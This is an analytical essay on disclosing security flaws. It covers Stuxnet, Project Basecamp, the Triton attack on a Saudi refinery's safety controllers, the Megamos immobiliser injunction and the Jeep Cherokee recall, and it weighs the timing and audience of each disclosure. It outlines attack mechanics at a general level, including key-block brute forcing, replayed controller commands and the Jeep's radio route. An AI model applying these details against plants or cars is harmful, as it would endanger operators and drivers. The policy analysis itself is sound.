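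Private finders hold stores of unfixed flaws too, often with much more detail. Project Zero normally restricts its unpublished reports to its own team and a few Google engineers who work with it. It declines most requests to share them, partly because wider sharing has increased the risk of leaks. Anthropic's store is probably much larger. At 21 reports a day, a finder that keeps each one private for 90 days holds about 1,900 at a time, compared with about 640 if it publishes after 30 days. Shorter deadlines therefore leave less to steal, but any flaw still unfixed on day 30 becomes public.

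## Industrial controller flaws after Stuxnet

Industrial plants are slow to install fixes, and some of the worst weaknesses in their equipment have no fix. Researchers have argued since 2010 over how much to publish about weaknesses that remain unfixed. The argument is mostly about programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small, rugged computers that open valves and run motors in factories, power stations and waterworks.

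### How outsiders explained Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the worm looked for one particular industrial system, changed the code on its Siemens controllers and hid the change. It also fed recorded sensor readings to the original control program, so the program responded as if nothing were wrong. According to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*, international inspectors noticed in January 2010 that workers were replacing centrifuges at an extraordinary rate. Later estimates put the number replaced at 1,000 to 2,000.

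The public learned how Stuxnet worked from outside analysts. Symantec, a US security company, started its investigation on 13 July 2010 and presented its findings at a conference that autumn. Ralph Langner, a German control-system consultant, and his team downloaded a copy of the worm and identified Iran's nuclear programme as the target. Langner (2011) says he published the trick with the recorded readings on 15 November 2010, and that Symantec confirmed it the following February. Stuxnet had spread to computers in many countries, so other experts could get a copy and check the analysts' work, whereas air accident investigators need access to the wreckage.

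Siemens said little publicly about Stuxnet. Digital Bond's *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011) complains that Siemens staff regularly spoke at security conferences but refused to discuss the worm. A Siemens executive told the German press that the company had removed every vulnerability the worm used. Langner replied that several remained, including a default database password. These accounts come from Siemens's critics, but they remained critical for a long time. *What Does The Attack on a Schneider Electric Triconex Safety System Mean* (2018) describes Siemens's response as years of "pure denial and marketing spin" and praises Schneider Electric for being much more open after an attack on its own equipment.

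### Dillon Beresford's withdrawn talk

In May 2011 Dillon Beresford, a researcher at the testing company NSS Labs, reported several flaws in Siemens's S7-1200 controller to ICS-CERT, the US Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems. He planned to demonstrate them at a conference in Dallas that month. Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011) reported that he withdrew at the last minute after discussions with ICS-CERT and Siemens. His chief executive, quoted in Infowarrior's *SCADA hack talk canceled after U.S., Siemens request*, said that nobody had threatened Beresford. He was worried about the risk to human life, and Siemens's proposed mitigation had failed.

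Digital Bond (2011) argued that the cancellation had turned a small or moderate story about the flaws into a cause célèbre, and noted that a US senator had since mentioned the flaws at least twice.

Siemens released a patch on 10 June, but ICS-CERT's *Siemens Simatic S7-1200 PLC Vulnerabilities* (2011) says the patch fixed only some of the flaws. In July ICS-CERT confirmed that one of Beresford's attacks also worked on the Siemens S7-200, S7-300 and S7-400 series. The attack consists of recording a genuine command and sending it again, and it worked even when the owner had set a password. Beresford presented his work at the Black Hat security conference in August.

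ICS-CERT (2011) explained why customers could not expect quick patches for every flaw. The industry had designed controllers to work easily with other equipment, and changing how they communicate could make a plant lose control of its process. The delay between the two conferences had given Siemens time to fix some bugs, but waiting a few more months would not have fixed the rest.

### Project Basecamp

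Digital Bond, a control-system security consultancy founded by Dale Peterson, disclosed flaws much more aggressively. On 19 January 2012 its Project Basecamp team presented flaws in six products from General Electric (GE), Rockwell, Schneider, Koyo and Schweitzer. According to ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, the researchers had not coordinated with the manufacturers or the government. They released two working exploits for GE's D20 controller in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. In April they added three more, including a Stuxnet-type attack on a Schneider controller.

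Many of the weaknesses were intended features of the controllers. Digital Bond coined the term "insecure by design" for a controller that an attacker can exploit using only its documented functions. Digital Bond (2013) gives the example of a controller that obeys a stop command without checking who sent it. GE's own setup software relied on one of the D20's weaknesses, so removing it would have broken the software. Wightman (2012), a Basecamp researcher, says that ICS-CERT had stopped counting designed-in weaknesses as vulnerabilities but resumed doing so after Basecamp.

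In Digital Bond's *Project Basecamp* (2012), Peterson says he wanted demonstrations so simple that executives at power and water companies would demand better controllers and pay for them. He did not expect to shame manufacturers into action. GE's D20 had a 1987 processor and an operating system that reached end of life in 1999, and GE had announced in 2010 that it would not address the product's security problems. Peterson's model was Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on that let anyone in a coffee shop hijack other people's Facebook and Twitter sessions. Websites fixed that weakness within months once ordinary users could see it, although researchers had described it more than two years earlier.

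Wightman admitted that publishing the tools was "kind of mean" and that he lost sleep over it. He expected someone to misuse them soon. But he thought governments already knew about the flaws, and that unskilled attackers would do little damage because they did not understand the plants. He thought they might understand them in five or ten years, so he preferred clumsy attacks now to effective ones later. Such flaws were also sold privately. An ICS-CERT newsletter (2012) reports on ReVuln, a Maltese company that sold industrial vulnerabilities to governments and other customers and refused to tell the manufacturers.

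Eric Byres, whose company Tofino Security sold protective devices for controllers, objected that Digital Bond was punishing the people it claimed to help. In Tofino Security's *Address SCADA Security Vulnerabilities NOW, Not Later*, he estimates that a project using a $10,000 controller typically needed $100,000 to $300,000 of design and commissioning work. Replacing a control system could also stop production for weeks. Companies might take years to approve such a project and might never approve one that only improved security.

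Byres acknowledged a commercial interest in this argument, but the costs he identified are a serious objection to Wightman's plan. Wightman proposed to accept some attacks in the short term, and the operators who would suffer them had no say. In October 2012, Wightman released tools for attacking CoDeSys, control software found in more than 200 controllers. Byres and his colleagues responded with free detection rules that operators could use immediately. Detection rules are only a partial remedy, though, and Digital Bond argued that attackers could easily avoid the ones for CoDeSys. In Digital Bond's *Insecure By Design* (2013), Peterson adds that an intruder can also use any unprotected feature an engineer wants.

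### Government advisories

ICS-CERT published alerts about new flaws and longer advisories about how to deal with them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later took over this work. If a manufacturer does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA's policy allows it to publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the manufacturer, even without a patch. Manufacturers that cooperate can have much longer.

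ICS-CERT also released some warnings in two stages. In July 2011 it put an advisory about Wonderware, a program for monitoring plants, on a restricted portal and delayed the public version so that users could install the update first. Two of the seven alerts about Beresford's work went only to the portal. Digital Bond declined to join the portal because members had to promise not to share the information. A restricted release can protect operators who have signed up, but it leaves out those who have never heard of the portal, who may well be the least prepared.

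In June 2022, ten years after Basecamp, the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a report on insecure design in industrial equipment. The first edition described 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten manufacturers. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* gives later totals of 61 vulnerabilities and 13 manufacturers. Many of the products had security certificates or were marketed as "secure by design". Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities* reports that 38% of the flaws could expose login details and 21% could let an attacker tamper with the device's built-in software. Nine involved protocols that did not check who sent a command.

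This time CISA (2022) had matching advisories with basic mitigations ready, whereas in 2012 ICS-CERT was still trying to confirm the Basecamp flaws when it issued its alert. Forescout expected many of the weaknesses to remain in working plants for a long time.

### Why patching takes so long

Waiting for a planned shutdown is only part of the delay in updating a controller. Engineers must first check that the update works with the rest of the equipment. A safety controller may also need a new assessment, because the assessor approved it with a particular software version. Some equipment is so old that the manufacturer no longer writes updates for it.

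Many controllers also contain software from another company. Suppose the supplier of that software takes five months to fix a flaw, the controller's manufacturer takes three months to add the fix to its product, and an assessor takes six months to approve the result. If plants shut down every three years, they wait another 18 months on average. The average plant therefore gets the fix 32 months after the original report. The patch gap, which starts when the manufacturer releases the approved update, is only 18 of those months.

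The first step can take a long time, as it has with CODESYS, the software that Wightman attacked in 2012. In July 2026, the Austrian company Limes Security reported about 40 flaws in CODESYS and related products. The worst lets an attacker who can reach a controller's programming interface take over the controller without a password. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reported on 3 December that 13 of the 26 affected products had a fix and the other 13 were due to get one that month. The affected products include a version for safety controllers, although nobody has shown that the flaw could defeat a certified safety function.

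The supplier announced the worst flaw at least 122 days after the report, so a strict 90-day deadline would have made it public at least a month earlier. About 30 of the other flaws were still private in December. Limes is withholding instructions for exploiting the flaws until most users have patches, a much more cautious approach than Digital Bond took with the same software. ThreatRoundup's *PLC2Shell* (2026) reports that CODESYS is in more than 10 million devices from over 500 manufacturers, often under the manufacturer's own brand, so many owners may not know they have it. Withholding the instructions gives only limited protection, because the official record also credits a researcher at a second company, Nozomi Networks, with finding the worst flaw.

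Some flaws never get a patch. In 2021 the security company Claroty disclosed a way to connect to Rockwell controllers and load malicious code onto them. Rockwell concluded that it could not fix this with a patch and told customers to take other precautions, such as keeping the controllers off the internet. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reported in March 2026 that attackers were using the flaw.

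### Whether public exploits changed manufacturers

Manufacturers now handle ordinary bugs much more openly than they did in 2011. *ICS Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Siemens, Schneider and Rockwell all published advisories on the same monthly date in October 2026, including 17 from Siemens. Public exploits may have contributed to this change, but so did Stuxnet and a growing number of private reports. ICS-CERT counted a 270% increase in reported industrial vulnerabilities in 2011, before Basecamp.

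Beresford's case is evidence against the claim that only public exploits made vendors act. Siemens released its first patch after he had cancelled his demonstration and before he presented the details. The publicity and the prospect of another talk probably pressured the company, but a disclosure deadline creates similar pressure without giving attackers a tool.

Insecure designs have changed much less. In *A Rising Tide* (2016), Bolshev, Larsen, Wightman and colleagues observed that the industry had become better at dealing with coding errors than with design flaws. OT:ICEFALL found the same kinds of weakness six years later. Customers were partly responsible. According to the blog post *Project Basecamp: Tempest in a Teapot* (2012), plant operators at a government-sponsored conference that year were more resistant than manufacturers to controllers that check who is sending a command. Peterson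 was right to try to persuade customers, but his exploits do not seem to have convinced enough of them to replace their equipment.

### What attackers reused

Nobody seems to have publicly tied a damaging attack to the Basecamp exploits. This is only weak evidence that they were harmless, because Wightman noted that many of the controllers did not log the attacks his team found. Attackers have used other published information since then.

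| Campaign | What attackers used | What owners could do |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli-made controllers, 2023 | Default passwords | Change the passwords |
| Rockwell controllers, 2026 | Probably the flaw disclosed in 2021 | Disconnect controllers from the internet |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Published flaws, default passwords and a public software library | Install patches, set passwords and block outside access |

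Tenable's *What to Know About CyberAv3ngers* attributes the first two campaigns to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. US agencies confirmed in April 2026 that attacks on controllers had disrupted operations and cost several organisations money. The Rockwell flaw's role is less certain than Tenable's account suggests. Tenable notes elsewhere that the agencies' advisory does not name the flaw, and that investigators have not confirmed its use in later attacks on water systems in Minnesota.

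*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by five US agencies including the NSA and CISA, describes attackers using AI to write scripts from public information. The targets include all four controller series affected by the attack that Beresford reported in 2011. The scripts use snap7, an open-source library that lets ordinary programs read and change a controller's memory. Keeping exploits secret gives little protection when legitimate engineering software can do this.

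AI has also weakened part of Wightman's argument, since unskilled attackers can now use it to write their own tools, though they still need to understand the plant. The agencies think the attackers are mainly reading data from controllers to learn about their targets before trying to disrupt them. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, calls this data gathering "the first half of an effects operation" and says the second half takes little effort.

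The agencies published their warning, including the network traffic and software that owners should look for. Attackers can also read it and change their methods. But many owners don't know that a contractor has connected their controllers to the internet, so a private warning would probably miss the people who most need it.

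## The Triton attack and what the safety community was told

Stuxnet sabotaged controllers that ran a process, but in 2017 intruders at a Saudi refinery attacked the safety instrumented system, which would shut the plant down in an emergency. Their malware, which researchers call Triton or Trisis, was the first known to target such equipment. It caused two costly shutdowns but no physical damage. Details of the attack reached safety engineers at other plants piecemeal over nearly five years. The closest thing to an accident report is Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which relied on public sources.

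### What the controller does and what Triton changed

The refinery used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the US industrial security company Dragos, explains that each controller has three processors running the same program. They vote on every output, and the controller drops a processor that disagrees with the other two. Voting protects well against random faults, which are unlikely to hit two processors in the same way at once, but much less well against someone who can change the program on all three.

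Engineers must turn a physical key on the controller to "program" before they can change its program, and should then turn it back to "run". At the refinery, the walk from the control room to the controllers took about ten minutes, according to a podcast by Rhysider, and several keys stayed on "program". Alarms warned the operators, but their procedures only required them to acknowledge the alarms once a day.

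Triton altered the controller's built-in software in memory, which let the attackers read, write and run code there while the controller appeared to work normally. Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, said in ITPro Today's *Schneider Exec on Why Triton Malware Still Matters* that the company never recovered the final instructions the attackers meant to load. Those instructions could have made the controllers ignore a dangerous condition. At this refinery, the worst result might have been an explosion or a release of poisonous hydrogen sulphide.

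The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) pointed out in an alert to plant operators that disabling the controllers would not by itself have caused an accident. But the attackers had also broken into the normal control system, so they could have tried to create the danger and remove the protection at the same time, like the intruder at the imaginary plant.

### Who knew what

Much of the public account comes from FireEye, a US security company that the refinery hired, and from Julian Gutmanis, a specialist who investigated before FireEye arrived.

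| Date | Who learned what | Who did not know | What a safety engineer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The refinery and Schneider knew that one controller had caused a shutdown | Neither recognised an attack | At the refinery, look for intruders; elsewhere, nothing |
| August 2017 | The refinery found the attack and brought in outside investigators | Most owners of the same controllers | Act only after a private warning |
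| November 2017 | Dragos told its customers and US agencies | Plants outside those circles | Customers could search for the malware |
| 14 December 2017 | FireEye and Dragos told the public | The public did not know about June | Check the keys and isolate the safety network |
| Late December 2017 | Anyone could copy the main malware files | The public still did not know about June | Ask specialists to test detection tools |
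| January 2018 | Schneider explained the flaw that Triton used | The public still did not know about June | Ask Schneider how to check the controllers |
| January 2019 | Gutmanis revealed the missed attack in June | The public did not officially know which plant it was | Reopen old reports of unexplained shutdowns |
| March 2019 | Journalists named the refinery as Petro Rabigh | The public lacked a full account of the attackers' route | Little more than before |
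| March 2022 | US prosecutors and the FBI described the alleged attack | Nobody had published the attackers' final instructions | Compare the attackers' steps with the plant's own records |

### The June shutdown

Idaho National Laboratory dates the first shutdown to 2 June 2017, a Friday, though Gutmanis recalled a Saturday evening. Both days fall on the Saudi weekend, when few engineers were at work. US prosecutors later alleged that the attackers had installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and that the controller detected a fault within minutes and shut the refinery down. The refinery restarted about a week later.

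Accounts of the examination differ. Gutmanis told a conference in January 2019 that Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), he said the inquiry had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. Schneider replied in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that its staff had not been on site. The company said the refinery had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them. E&E News, which named the refinery two months later, reported that Schneider specialists had also run tests on site.

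In all three accounts, engineers were looking for a broken part. Sending a suspect part to its maker makes sense when the problem may be wear, but Triton existed only in the controller's memory. Schneider said that disconnecting the processors from power had cleared that memory, so its laboratory could not have found the malware.

The laboratory found no fault, which left the shutdown unexplained. The invented figures below show what an engineer at the imaginary plant could do with a similar result. Suppose that intruders cause one in 1,000 unexplained shutdowns, that an attack always produces the three findings below, and that the findings are otherwise unrelated.

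| Finding | How often it accompanies an innocent fault | Chance of an attack after this finding |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory finds no fault | 30% | 0.3% |
| The controller's key was on "program" | 10% | 3.2% |
| Someone logged in remotely to the programming workstation just before the shutdown | 1% | 77% |

After the first two findings, an equipment fault is still much more likely than an attack. The login makes an attack the more likely cause, but the engineer will learn of it only if someone checks the records. A team that counts only random failures has in effect set the starting chance of an attack to zero, and no later finding can raise it.

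### Whether an earlier warning was possible

The refinery could probably have discovered the attack in June. The intruders had installed a back door on a workstation on 29 May, and copying that computer's contents might have exposed it. Firewall records later helped Gutmanis's team trace the intruders' connections. The refinery's antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool, although Dark Reading doesn't say when.

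Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the refinery could have understood the attack within ten days if staff had noticed the clearest signs earlier. That seems optimistic, because the researchers chose the signs knowing how the attack had unfolded, whereas staff would have had to pick them out from ordinary logins and alarms.

Apparently only the attackers knew about this attack in June, so no outsider could have warned the refinery, and secrecy between companies did not cause the August shutdown. The general danger was already known, however. Bryan Singer of the security company IOActive said in Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* (2018) that his team had predicted almost eight years earlier that attackers could alter a safety controller's built-in software. That prediction did not lead anyone to check for intruders in June, although a documented attack on another plant might have been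 more persuasive.

### From August to December

On 4 August six controllers at the refinery failed and triggered a second shutdown. If six controllers each fail by chance once in ten years, one of them will fail about every 20 months, so the June failure looked ordinary. The chance that all six would fail independently on a given day is about one in two billion trillion. The August failures therefore almost certainly had a shared cause, though it could still have been innocent, such as a faulty update.

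Even so, when colleagues asked Gutmanis to join a call about the shutdown, they described it as a mechanical problem and did not mention June. He became alarmed when he heard about strange logins on a Friday night. His team travelled to the refinery, found the attackers' tools on a workstation, and copied the computer's contents before the attackers deleted them. A Saudi financial news site had reported on 14 August that the refinery had resolved a "brief outage".

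Gutmanis's employer had more than 170 plants to check. His team also contacted other petrochemical, oil and gas companies in Saudi Arabia, and a colleague briefed the government. This sharing was useful, but it depended largely on who knew the investigators. Operators of a refinery in another country that used the same controllers could easily have heard nothing.

Dragos found the malware independently in mid-November. It told its customers first, then the US Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, its partners and the electricity industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), whose members exchange threat information. FireEye then told Dragos that it was already investigating. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told Rhysider he had agreed to hold his company's public report until FireEye published.

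FireEye published its report on 14 December, 132 days after the August shutdown, and did not name the refinery (Lemos, 2017, *TRITON Attack Targeted Critical Infrastructure, Security Firm Says*). Dragos then released its own analysis. Schneider sent its customers a security notice when the reports came out. A week later, the Canadian alert repeated Schneider's main advice, which plants could follow without understanding the malware's code: isolate safety networks, lock controllers in cabinets and set an alarm for any key left on "program".

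### The leaked files and Schneider's presentation

Within about a week of the reports, the malware's main files were public. Automation World reported that Schneider had uploaded one of them to VirusTotal, a Google-owned site that scans files for malware and shares them with other users. The refinery had uploaded another. Schneider quickly removed its file when asked, but people had already copied it to other public sites, so anyone could combine the two files to recreate Triton.

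Schneider responded that an attack would work only on one older type of controller, and only if the attacker could reach the safety network while the key was set to "program". These conditions made the leak less dangerous, and owners could learn from them how to block an attack. FireEye announced in April 2019 that the same group had broken into a second facility, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. The second break-in is not evidence that the leak helped attackers, because this group already had the malware.

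Schneider presented its findings at S4, an industrial security conference in Miami, in January 2018. Its engineers had fixed bugs in Triton so they could run it, and found that it used a previously unknown flaw in the controller. Dragos, which did not have all the files, had concluded in December that Triton used no vulnerability.

The correction changed what owners needed to do. If the attackers had only misused normal features, an owner might turn the key back to "run" and consider the problem solved. But an already infected controller would still carry out the attackers' commands with the key in either position. Owners also needed new software to remove the flaw, which Schneider released in June 2018.

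### When to publish

Dragos's policy is never to be the first to reveal a new industrial threat publicly. Dragos argues in its report that plants benefit from time to prepare without public attention, and that press coverage can quickly become sensational. Lee also worried that publishing details of an attack gives other groups a blueprint. Attackers seem to value such information. FireEye observed someone at a Moscow research institute reading public reports about Triton, and prosecutors allege that the attackers broke into the refinery again to learn how it had responded.

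In Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats* (2018), Schneider executives urged companies to report attacks so that others could protect themselves. *What Does The Attack on a Schneider Electric Triconex Safety System Mean* credited the company with setting a new standard for manufacturers and noted that no disaster had followed. It also expressed hope that the refinery would stay anonymous, so that future victims would be willing to share what they knew.

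Schneider had commercial reasons to tell this story, since it could emphasise that its controllers had shut the refinery down safely and that the customer had left the keys in the wrong position. It was also more open with some people than with others. Gutmanis complained that his team had shared its findings with Schneider but first heard Schneider's analysis at the Miami conference. Schneider said the refinery had asked it to communicate only with FireEye.

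Dragos and Schneider both eventually published, so the harder question is whom to tell in the months before publication. Dragos gave its paying customers about four weeks' head start. Plants that could not afford such a service, and might well have had weaker defences, had to wait.

Schneider could have helped more owners of its controllers. Peter Swire's argument for secrecy is strongest when defenders can identify who is on their side, and Schneider knew how many of these controllers it had made and later offered every owner a check for the malware. In September, it could have written to owners about the keys and network isolation without describing Triton. The letter might have leaked, but by then the attackers knew that the refinery had discovered them. By staying silent, Schneider mainly kept the news from other owners and from rival attackers, and those attackers could have done little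 with advice to turn a key.

### The missing June attack

For 17 months after the August 2017 shutdown, the public account was fairly reassuring, because a safety system had detected an attack and led investigators to it. But in January 2019, Gutmanis revealed in a talk that an equipment examination had missed the same attackers two months before the shutdown. This was more useful to safety engineers than the refinery's name or the attackers' nationality.

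Lee told Rhysider that companies rarely need to know which country attacked them to improve their defences, but that governments need to know because they can impose penalties. In March 2022 the United States unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of the Moscow institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that the charges are only allegations. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes the alleged steps, including a login from a data server that gave the attackers access to the safety workstation. Engineers could check other plants for a similar route.

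On the same day, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that plants were still using the vulnerable controllers, almost four years after Schneider released the fix. It recommended regular checks of the physical keys.

### Effects on safety practice

Safety standards had begun to address attacks before Triton. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a security assessment as well as the usual hazard analysis. StJohn-Green and Wetherill object in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (2019) that the standard does not define the assessment or specify when to repeat it. They want engineers to reassess the risk whenever someone discovers a relevant vulnerability, instead of waiting for a scheduled date.

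They also found that the main security standards for industrial equipment, including IEC 62443, did not explain how to combine safety and security requirements. Kling advised buyers to demand products certified to IEC 62443. That may help, but OT:ICEFALL later found insecure designs in many certified products. After Triton, at least one manufacturer told customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network.

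StJohn-Green and Wetherill trace the underlying problem to the assumptions that failures are random and independent and that the people using the system are honest. Failure records and accident investigations should correct these assumptions, but if a plant records an attack as an equipment fault, the records will support them instead. The June shutdown could have been recorded as another unexplained failure.

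A plant could decide on its own to look for intruders after every unexplained shutdown. Dragos suggested in December 2017 that executives ask whether their investigations did this. But engineers still need shared incident details to know what to save and where to look. From the June case, they can learn to copy the controller's memory and the workstation's records, where possible, before anyone disconnects the power. Schneider did not publicly explain that the memory had been lost until 2019, when it answered Gutmanis's criticism.

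## Vehicle security flaws from the Jeep recall to UN Regulation 155

Cars, like plant controllers, stay in use for many years and can be hard to update, but most car owners are not engineers. Two cases between 2012 and 2015 raised the question of how much these owners should be told about security flaws. In the earlier case, an English court delayed the publication of a paper about car keys by two years. The later case led to the first vehicle recall over cybersecurity.

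### The Megamos injunction

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless a particular chip is nearby, usually inside the key. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used a chip called Megamos Crypto, which proves its identity with a 96-bit secret key and a cipher that the manufacturer kept secret. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) explain how they worked out the cipher from commercial key-programming software and found three ways to recover the secret key.

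One attack broke the cipher itself, using two recorded exchanges between a car and its key. Another worked because some car makers had set the first third of the cryptographic key to zeros.

The third attack got around the length of the key. Guessing all 96 bits together could take 2^96 attempts, far too many for any computer. But many of the chips let anyone overwrite the secret key, 16 bits at a time. A thief could replace one block with a guess, then replay a message recorded from the car. If the chip still accepted the message, the guess was right. Six blocks need at most

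6 × 2^16 = 393,216

attempts. The researchers found a shortcut that halved this number and took about 30 minutes.

The researchers told the chip's manufacturer about their findings in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish. According to Bitdefender, Volkswagen did not hear from them directly until May 2013. Volkswagen asked them to remove the sensitive codes from the paper and went to court when they refused. On 25 June, the High Court in London temporarily banned them from publishing the technical content.

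York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* summarises the judge's reasoning. He thought Volkswagen or Thales, which had developed the cipher, would probably win at trial because the legitimacy of the key-programming software was in doubt. He accepted that academic free speech was very valuable but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The University of Birmingham, where Garcia worked, told Satter (2013) that it was disappointed but respected the decision.

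Verdult and colleagues gave their conference talk that August without its main technical details. They also published a hash of the withheld paper so that they could later prove what they had written. Anthropic now does the same with unpublished flaws. The paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

The delay probably did little to protect cars already on the road. By 2015 the researchers understood that the industry had dealt with the two attacks that relied on badly configured chips, but stopping the attack on the cipher required a new design. The injunction mainly kept instructions from less skilled thieves, because the key-programming software had been online since 2009 and a skilled thief could have made the same discovery. The police had told the researchers about unexplained thefts and suspected that thieves were using electronic devices.

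It also kept owners from learning that anyone with a suitable reader could lock the chip's memory and block the 30-minute attack. Few owners would have bought a reader, but dealers and locksmiths could have locked the memory for them. Fortune (2015) quoted a report that electronic "keyless" theft made up 42% of car thefts in London, but that figure covers several methods, so it doesn't show how many thefts involved Megamos. The two sides eventually agreed to remove one sentence, so they might have been able to reach a similar agreement in 2013.

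### The Jeep Cherokee

By 2011, university researchers had taken control of a car remotely, but they did not name the model or explain their attacks in detail. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the consultancy IOActive then published full details of attacks on a Ford and a Toyota. Car makers objected that the pair had needed physical access, and Toyota said its priority was preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by describing a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

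The Jeep's radio had a mobile connection through Sprint, and one of its ports accepted commands from anyone. The researchers used the radio to reprogram a second chip to send messages to the computers controlling the engine, brakes and steering. The most dangerous commands usually worked only below about 5 to 10 miles per hour, because those computers ignored them at higher speeds.

Chrysler, then formally named FCA US, already knew about the port. According to a chronology FCA US (2015) gave the regulator, an outside tester found it in January 2014. The company began closing it in new cars that July but did nothing for the cars it had already sold.

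Miller and Valasek first contacted Chrysler in October 2014 about an exposed service on the radio. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the second chip, and said they would present their work in August. In May they added that an attacker could reach the radio over the mobile network. Chrysler released a software update on 16 July, about three weeks before the talk.

On 21 July *Wired* published an account of a demonstration on a highway near St. Louis. Its writer, Andy Greenberg, was driving a Jeep when the researchers, by arrangement, disabled the transmission. *Fortune* reported that a large lorry bore down on the slowing car. The researchers later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The demonstration got the industry's attention, but the researchers could have avoided putting other drivers at risk by using a closed track.

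Owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. Sprint acted much faster by blocking the port on its own network, which by 23 July had removed the known long-range risk, even for owners who had never heard of the flaw. Chrysler estimated that the remaining short-range risk affected only the 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, or about 42,000 vehicles. Most plant operators have no comparable network provider that can protect every controller at once.

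The researchers' paper, more than 90 pages long, gave the port number, the order of the steps and some of the messages that controlled the car. The researchers held back their altered software for the second chip, which *Wired* said had taken months to develop. A skilled team could still have repeated that work, but by the time it finished, the network block would have stopped it from attacking cars across the country.

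Chrysler told Claims Journal (*Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months*, 2015) that it opposed publishing "how-to" information that could help criminals. It also said it had not known the precise method before July, which is hard to reconcile with the reports Miller and Valasek say they sent in March and May. Older cars had gone 18 months without a fix, so the planned talk seems to have helped them get one.

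### Security flaws as safety defects

A car maker in the United States must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five days of discovering a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA publishes the notice online. Chrysler did not file one in 2014 because it did not consider the open port a safety defect.

On 15 July 2015, FCA US (Chrysler) told NHTSA that it planned to send dealers repair instructions in a service bulletin and to write to owners. NHTSA asked for a recall on 21 July, and FCA US filed the notice two days later while still denying that there was a defect. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) lists 1,416,376 vehicles and gives the estimated percentage with the defect as 0.

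The public notice listed the affected models, what an intruder might do and how to get the update. It contained no port number or commands, so it gave attackers little help. However, Chrysler could have misled owners by writing that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek had needed a car to develop the attack, but before the network block they could have attacked someone else's Jeep from anywhere in the country.

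The day after Chrysler's filing, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked and whether other car makers used similar radios. The following January, Claims Journal (2016) reported that NHTSA had found that the recall had closed the opening and that similar radios in Volkswagens, Audis and Bentleys had safeguards.

Car makers must also report how many vehicles they have repaired. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by its first report in October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017. These figures include vehicles that needed no repair. The public could therefore see how quickly the patch gap was closing, which is rarely possible with industrial controllers.

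The law on defects had developed around parts that break. To prove a defect, NHTSA often relied on a significant number of failures. The *ODI Resume* (2015) for the Jeep inquiry listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration. NHTSA (2016) later explained that if it knows the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet. A car can therefore be recalled before anyone attacks it.

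How far this applies to security is less clear. NHTSA warned in a draft of the 2016 guidance, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies Offered by Both OE*, that it might require a recall if a flaw gave outsiders remote access to critical safety systems. The agency left cybersecurity out of the final version but said it still had authority over the subject.

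NHTSA also put off saying whether a car maker could escape enforcement by first sharing a flaw with the government as a "cyber threat indicator" under a 2015 law. Hemmersbaugh (2016), in *16-002006 Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, promised that the agency would discuss this in its response to comments on the draft, but in the final guidance the agency deferred all comments on cybersecurity. The question mattered because car makers were setting up their own Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

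NHTSA has not treated every security weakness as a defect. Videos on social media showed thieves how to steal Hyundai and Kia cars that lacked immobilisers, and some of the thefts ended in fatal crashes. The agency declined to seek a recall in 2023 and attributed the danger to criminal acts. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general announced a settlement that requires the companies to offer free anti-theft hardware and fit immobilisers to future US cars.

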